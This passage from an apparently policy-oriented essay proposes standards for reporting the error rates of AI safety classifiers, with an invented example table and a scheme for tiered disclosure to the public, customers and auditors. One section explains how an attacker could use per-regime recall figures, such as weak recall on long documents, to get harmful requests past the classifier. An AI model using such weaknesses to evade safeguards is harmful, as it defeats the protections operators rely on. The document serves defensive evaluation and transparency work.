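Most of this also applies to classifiers. But *STREAM* concerns what a model can do, so it has no items for a classifier's threshold, its false positive rate or the weights used in an average. It also rates only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could follow it perfectly while describing a poor test.

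*AILuminate* (2025), a safety benchmark for AI systems from the industry group MLCommons, gives more weight to the needs of nontechnical readers. It gives each system a single overall grade, because people often have to make a yes-or-no decision about buying or releasing it, and separate grades for each hazard. That is a good reason to keep an average at the top of any report. But the benchmark sets its grades relative to the best accessible current systems. If classifiers were graded this way and all of them were bad at long documents, one could still look good.

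OpenAI's card for its classifier of child abuse images is the closest existing example of a public classifier report. Besides the results described earlier, the card has sections on intended uses and known limitations. The April article suggests further breakdowns for such cards, such as by region and by whether an image is a photograph or AI-generated.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a good model for reporting the numbers. It evaluates an automated grader that decides whether a jailbreak succeeded. For each subject, it reports false positive and false negative rates at a stated threshold, with the number of examples and a 95% interval for each rate.

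Its treatment of labels is less convincing. The team had people reexamine all 84 responses on which the grader and the first human label disagreed, without showing them either verdict. This cut the number of missed jailbreaks from 74 to 58 and the number of false positives from 10 to 8. But the team didn't recheck responses on which the two agreed, so it couldn't find errors they shared, and the procedure could only make the grader look better. A fair check would also include a random sample of the agreements.

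*Beyond accuracy* (2026), a study of AI in public services, compared its own experiments with UK guidance and the EU AI Act. The guidance and the Act both call for relevant checks, such as repeating prompts or testing for consistent performance, but they don't consistently specify how to report the results. In the experiments, the same threshold flagged very different shares of outputs in different configurations, although a problem with extracting the scores makes this finding less certain. A report that states only the threshold therefore doesn't show how many cases would reach human reviewers.

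### A minimum report

These proposals and the problems described in earlier sections suggest a one-page report. The table shows an example for an invented classifier that screens text requests to a chatbot.

| Item | Entry for the invented classifier |
|---|---|
| Version and test date | Version 2.3, tested on November 2, 2026 |
| Policy it enforces | Blocks help with weapons, hacking and fraud; allows educational questions on all subjects |
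| Threshold in use | 0.62 for all inputs |
| Average recall | 91.8% |
| Average false positive rate | 0.8% |
| Weights behind the averages | Each regime's share of all requests in October 2026 |
| Worst recall | 42%, in long English documents |
| Worst false positive rate | 9.0%, in biology and chemistry |
| Sample size | 300 harmful and 2,000 harmless inputs per regime |
| Labels | Two people per input, with a third to settle disagreements |
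| Not tested | Long documents outside English, Hindi in Latin letters, other languages |

The policy is included so that readers can tell a deliberate block from a mistake. The results by regime follow, with 95% intervals in brackets. Each input belongs to only one regime, so the weights add up to 100%. "Long" means over 20,000 tokens, and the other regimes contain only shorter inputs.

| Regime | Weight | Recall | False positive rate | Harmful requests answered by the full system |
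|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, general | 78% | 95% (92–97%) | 0.3% (0.1–0.7%) | 1% (0–3%) |
| English, biology and chemistry | 4% | 96% (93–98%) | 9.0% (7.8–10.3%) | 0.3% (0–2%) |
| English, code | 12% | 84% (79–88%) | 1.5% (1.1–2.1%) | 7% (5–10%) |
| English, long documents | 3% | 42% (37–48%) | 0.5% (0.3–0.9%) | 22% (18–27%) |
| Hindi | 2% | 88% (84–91%) | 0.8% (0.5–1.3%) | 3% (2–6%) |
| Swahili | 1% | 71% (66–76%) | 1.2% (0.8–1.8%) | 5% (3–8%) |

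The last column comes from sending the same harmful requests through the classifier and the model together. The classifier missed 87 of the 300 Swahili requests, but the model answered only 15 of those. The model answered 66 of the 174 long-document requests that the classifier missed. Swahili speakers are therefore better protected than the classifier's recall suggests, while long documents remain a problem even with both safeguards. Without this column, a developer might work on the wrong regime.

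The weights matter because the developer doesn't know how harmful requests are distributed. It sees only the ones it catches, so it weights each regime by its share of all requests. If 30% of harmful requests came in long documents instead of 3%, average recall would fall from 91.8% to 78%. Readers can do this calculation themselves because the report includes the separate figures.

The same is true of false positives. Biology and chemistry make up 4% of requests but 44% of false positives, because their false positive rate is 9.0% and the average is 0.82% (0.04 × 9.0% = 0.36%, which is 44% of 0.82%). A university that saw the 9.0% rate could decide that it needs a different product or special access, whereas the average would have seemed harmless.

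A fixed list of regimes can't suit every classifier. One that screens images needs rows for drawings, photographs and AI-generated pictures, and one that protects a coding tool needs rows for several kinds of code. A standards body could set a core list for each type of classifier and let developers add rows but not remove any. A large developer can easily run the full test above, which uses 1,800 harmful inputs and 12,000 harmless ones, but it could be too much for a small open-source project. A report that covered fewer regimes and listed the untested ones would still be useful.

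With 300 examples per regime and such a large difference, chance can't explain the worst regime's recall of 42%. A developer with only 25 examples per regime should retest the apparent worst one on fresh inputs before publishing its name.

### Who should see what

Publishing this table would be risky if the classifier guarded against a serious danger. Suppose an attacker makes six attempts. Without the table, the attacker tries each regime once and gets at least one harmful answer 34% of the time. With the table, the attacker uses long documents for all six attempts, and the chance rises to 77%. Both figures are too high because they assume that attempts are independent. A patient attacker would find the weakness without the table, but having it would save time and reduce the number of flags that could lead to a ban.

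Developers can limit this cost by giving different readers different amounts of detail.

| Information | Public | Vetted customers | Auditors and regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version, date, policy, averages and weights | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| False positive rate by regime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall by regime, everyday harms | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Recall by regime, most dangerous harms | Worst figure without the regime's name, until the developer repairs the gap | Only regimes they need to protect their users | Yes |
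| Results at other thresholds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Missed inputs and successful attacks | No | No | Yes |

Developers can publish false positive rates for every classifier. Knowing that a classifier blocks too many harmless biology questions helps the people it blocks a lot and is of little use to an attacker. Anthropic already publishes a detailed list of the cyber requests its classifiers should block and allow, so the error rates for harmless requests would be a small addition.

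For the most dangerous harms, the public would learn that recall falls to 42% in some regime, but not which one. This keeps some pressure on the developer. The list of untested regimes needs the same treatment, because attackers could use it too. A developer could be tempted to classify every embarrassing result as dangerous, so someone outside the company has to check what it withholds.

Customers need more detail than the public because they can act on it. A bank that screens contracts could split them into chunks or lower the threshold for flagging them. Developers would have to check who these customers are, since an attacker can also open an account. ROOST reports that organizations have to apply for OpenAI's child abuse classifier, and that to be approved they must be able to review flagged images and report them to the authorities' clearinghouse. A developer could give the fuller results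 to customers it approves in this way. Confidential figures will sometimes leak, so these results shouldn't include examples of successful attacks.

Auditors need to see everything, including the details withheld from the public. *STREAM* recommends that developers give sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, instead of publishing them, and include a statement from that party in the public report. For a classifier, the statement could confirm that the developer tested the full list of regimes, that the published averages are correct, and that there is good reason to hide the names left out.

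Anthropic has used such arrangements in its risk reports. In its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6, it gave two reasons for removing text, which were that the text would increase the risk of misuse or would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit. The second reason is harder to apply to error rates, because a recall figure reveals very little about how a classifier works, though competitors might use it in their sales pitches.

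Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits the company to disclosing that each redaction exists and trying to explain it briefly. At least 200 employees get the unredacted report. These rules help, but readers may still not know which claims a redaction affects. According to the security blogger's commentary, the August 2026 report lists ten measures that protect Anthropic's models from theft and removes the caveats on six of them, without identifying which six.

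The policy also describes outside reviewers, with no financial interest in Anthropic, who would receive nearly everything and publicly judge whether the redactions are reasonable. This review is mandatory only if a report both covers a model that could automate AI research and has redactions that prevent outsiders from assessing the risk, or if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests one. The Next Web noted that the trust had not requested one for the August report. Mowshowitz praises how much Anthropic disclosed but writes that he would at least request a review next time.

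METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed several of these reports. For a pilot report in 2025, Anthropic showed METR all the redacted text and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined part of the August report for METR. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

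A reviewer who only reads a report can judge its reasoning but can't check whether a recall of 96% is correct. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, similarly criticizes Anthropic's risk reports for relying largely on what the company says about itself, though it considers them valuable for transparency. Auditors of a classifier should therefore be able to run their own inputs through it at the threshold in use.

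The April article proposes closed evaluation servers for this purpose. A trusted organization, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, would keep a set of labeled images that developers never see. Developers would submit their classifiers, and the organization would return results in a standard format, broken down by type of content and demographic group. It would test every classifier on the same images, so buyers could compare them. Developers couldn't choose the regimes or train on the test set.

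The same approach could work for text, using harmful requests of many lengths and in many languages. It would be harder to apply to a classifier that runs inside a larger system, such as an activation probe, because the developer would have to submit the model too. The organization could instead send its inputs to the developer's live service, but the developer would then see the test and could prepare for the next one. The organization would therefore have to replace the inputs regularly, which would be costly in languages with few qualified annotators.
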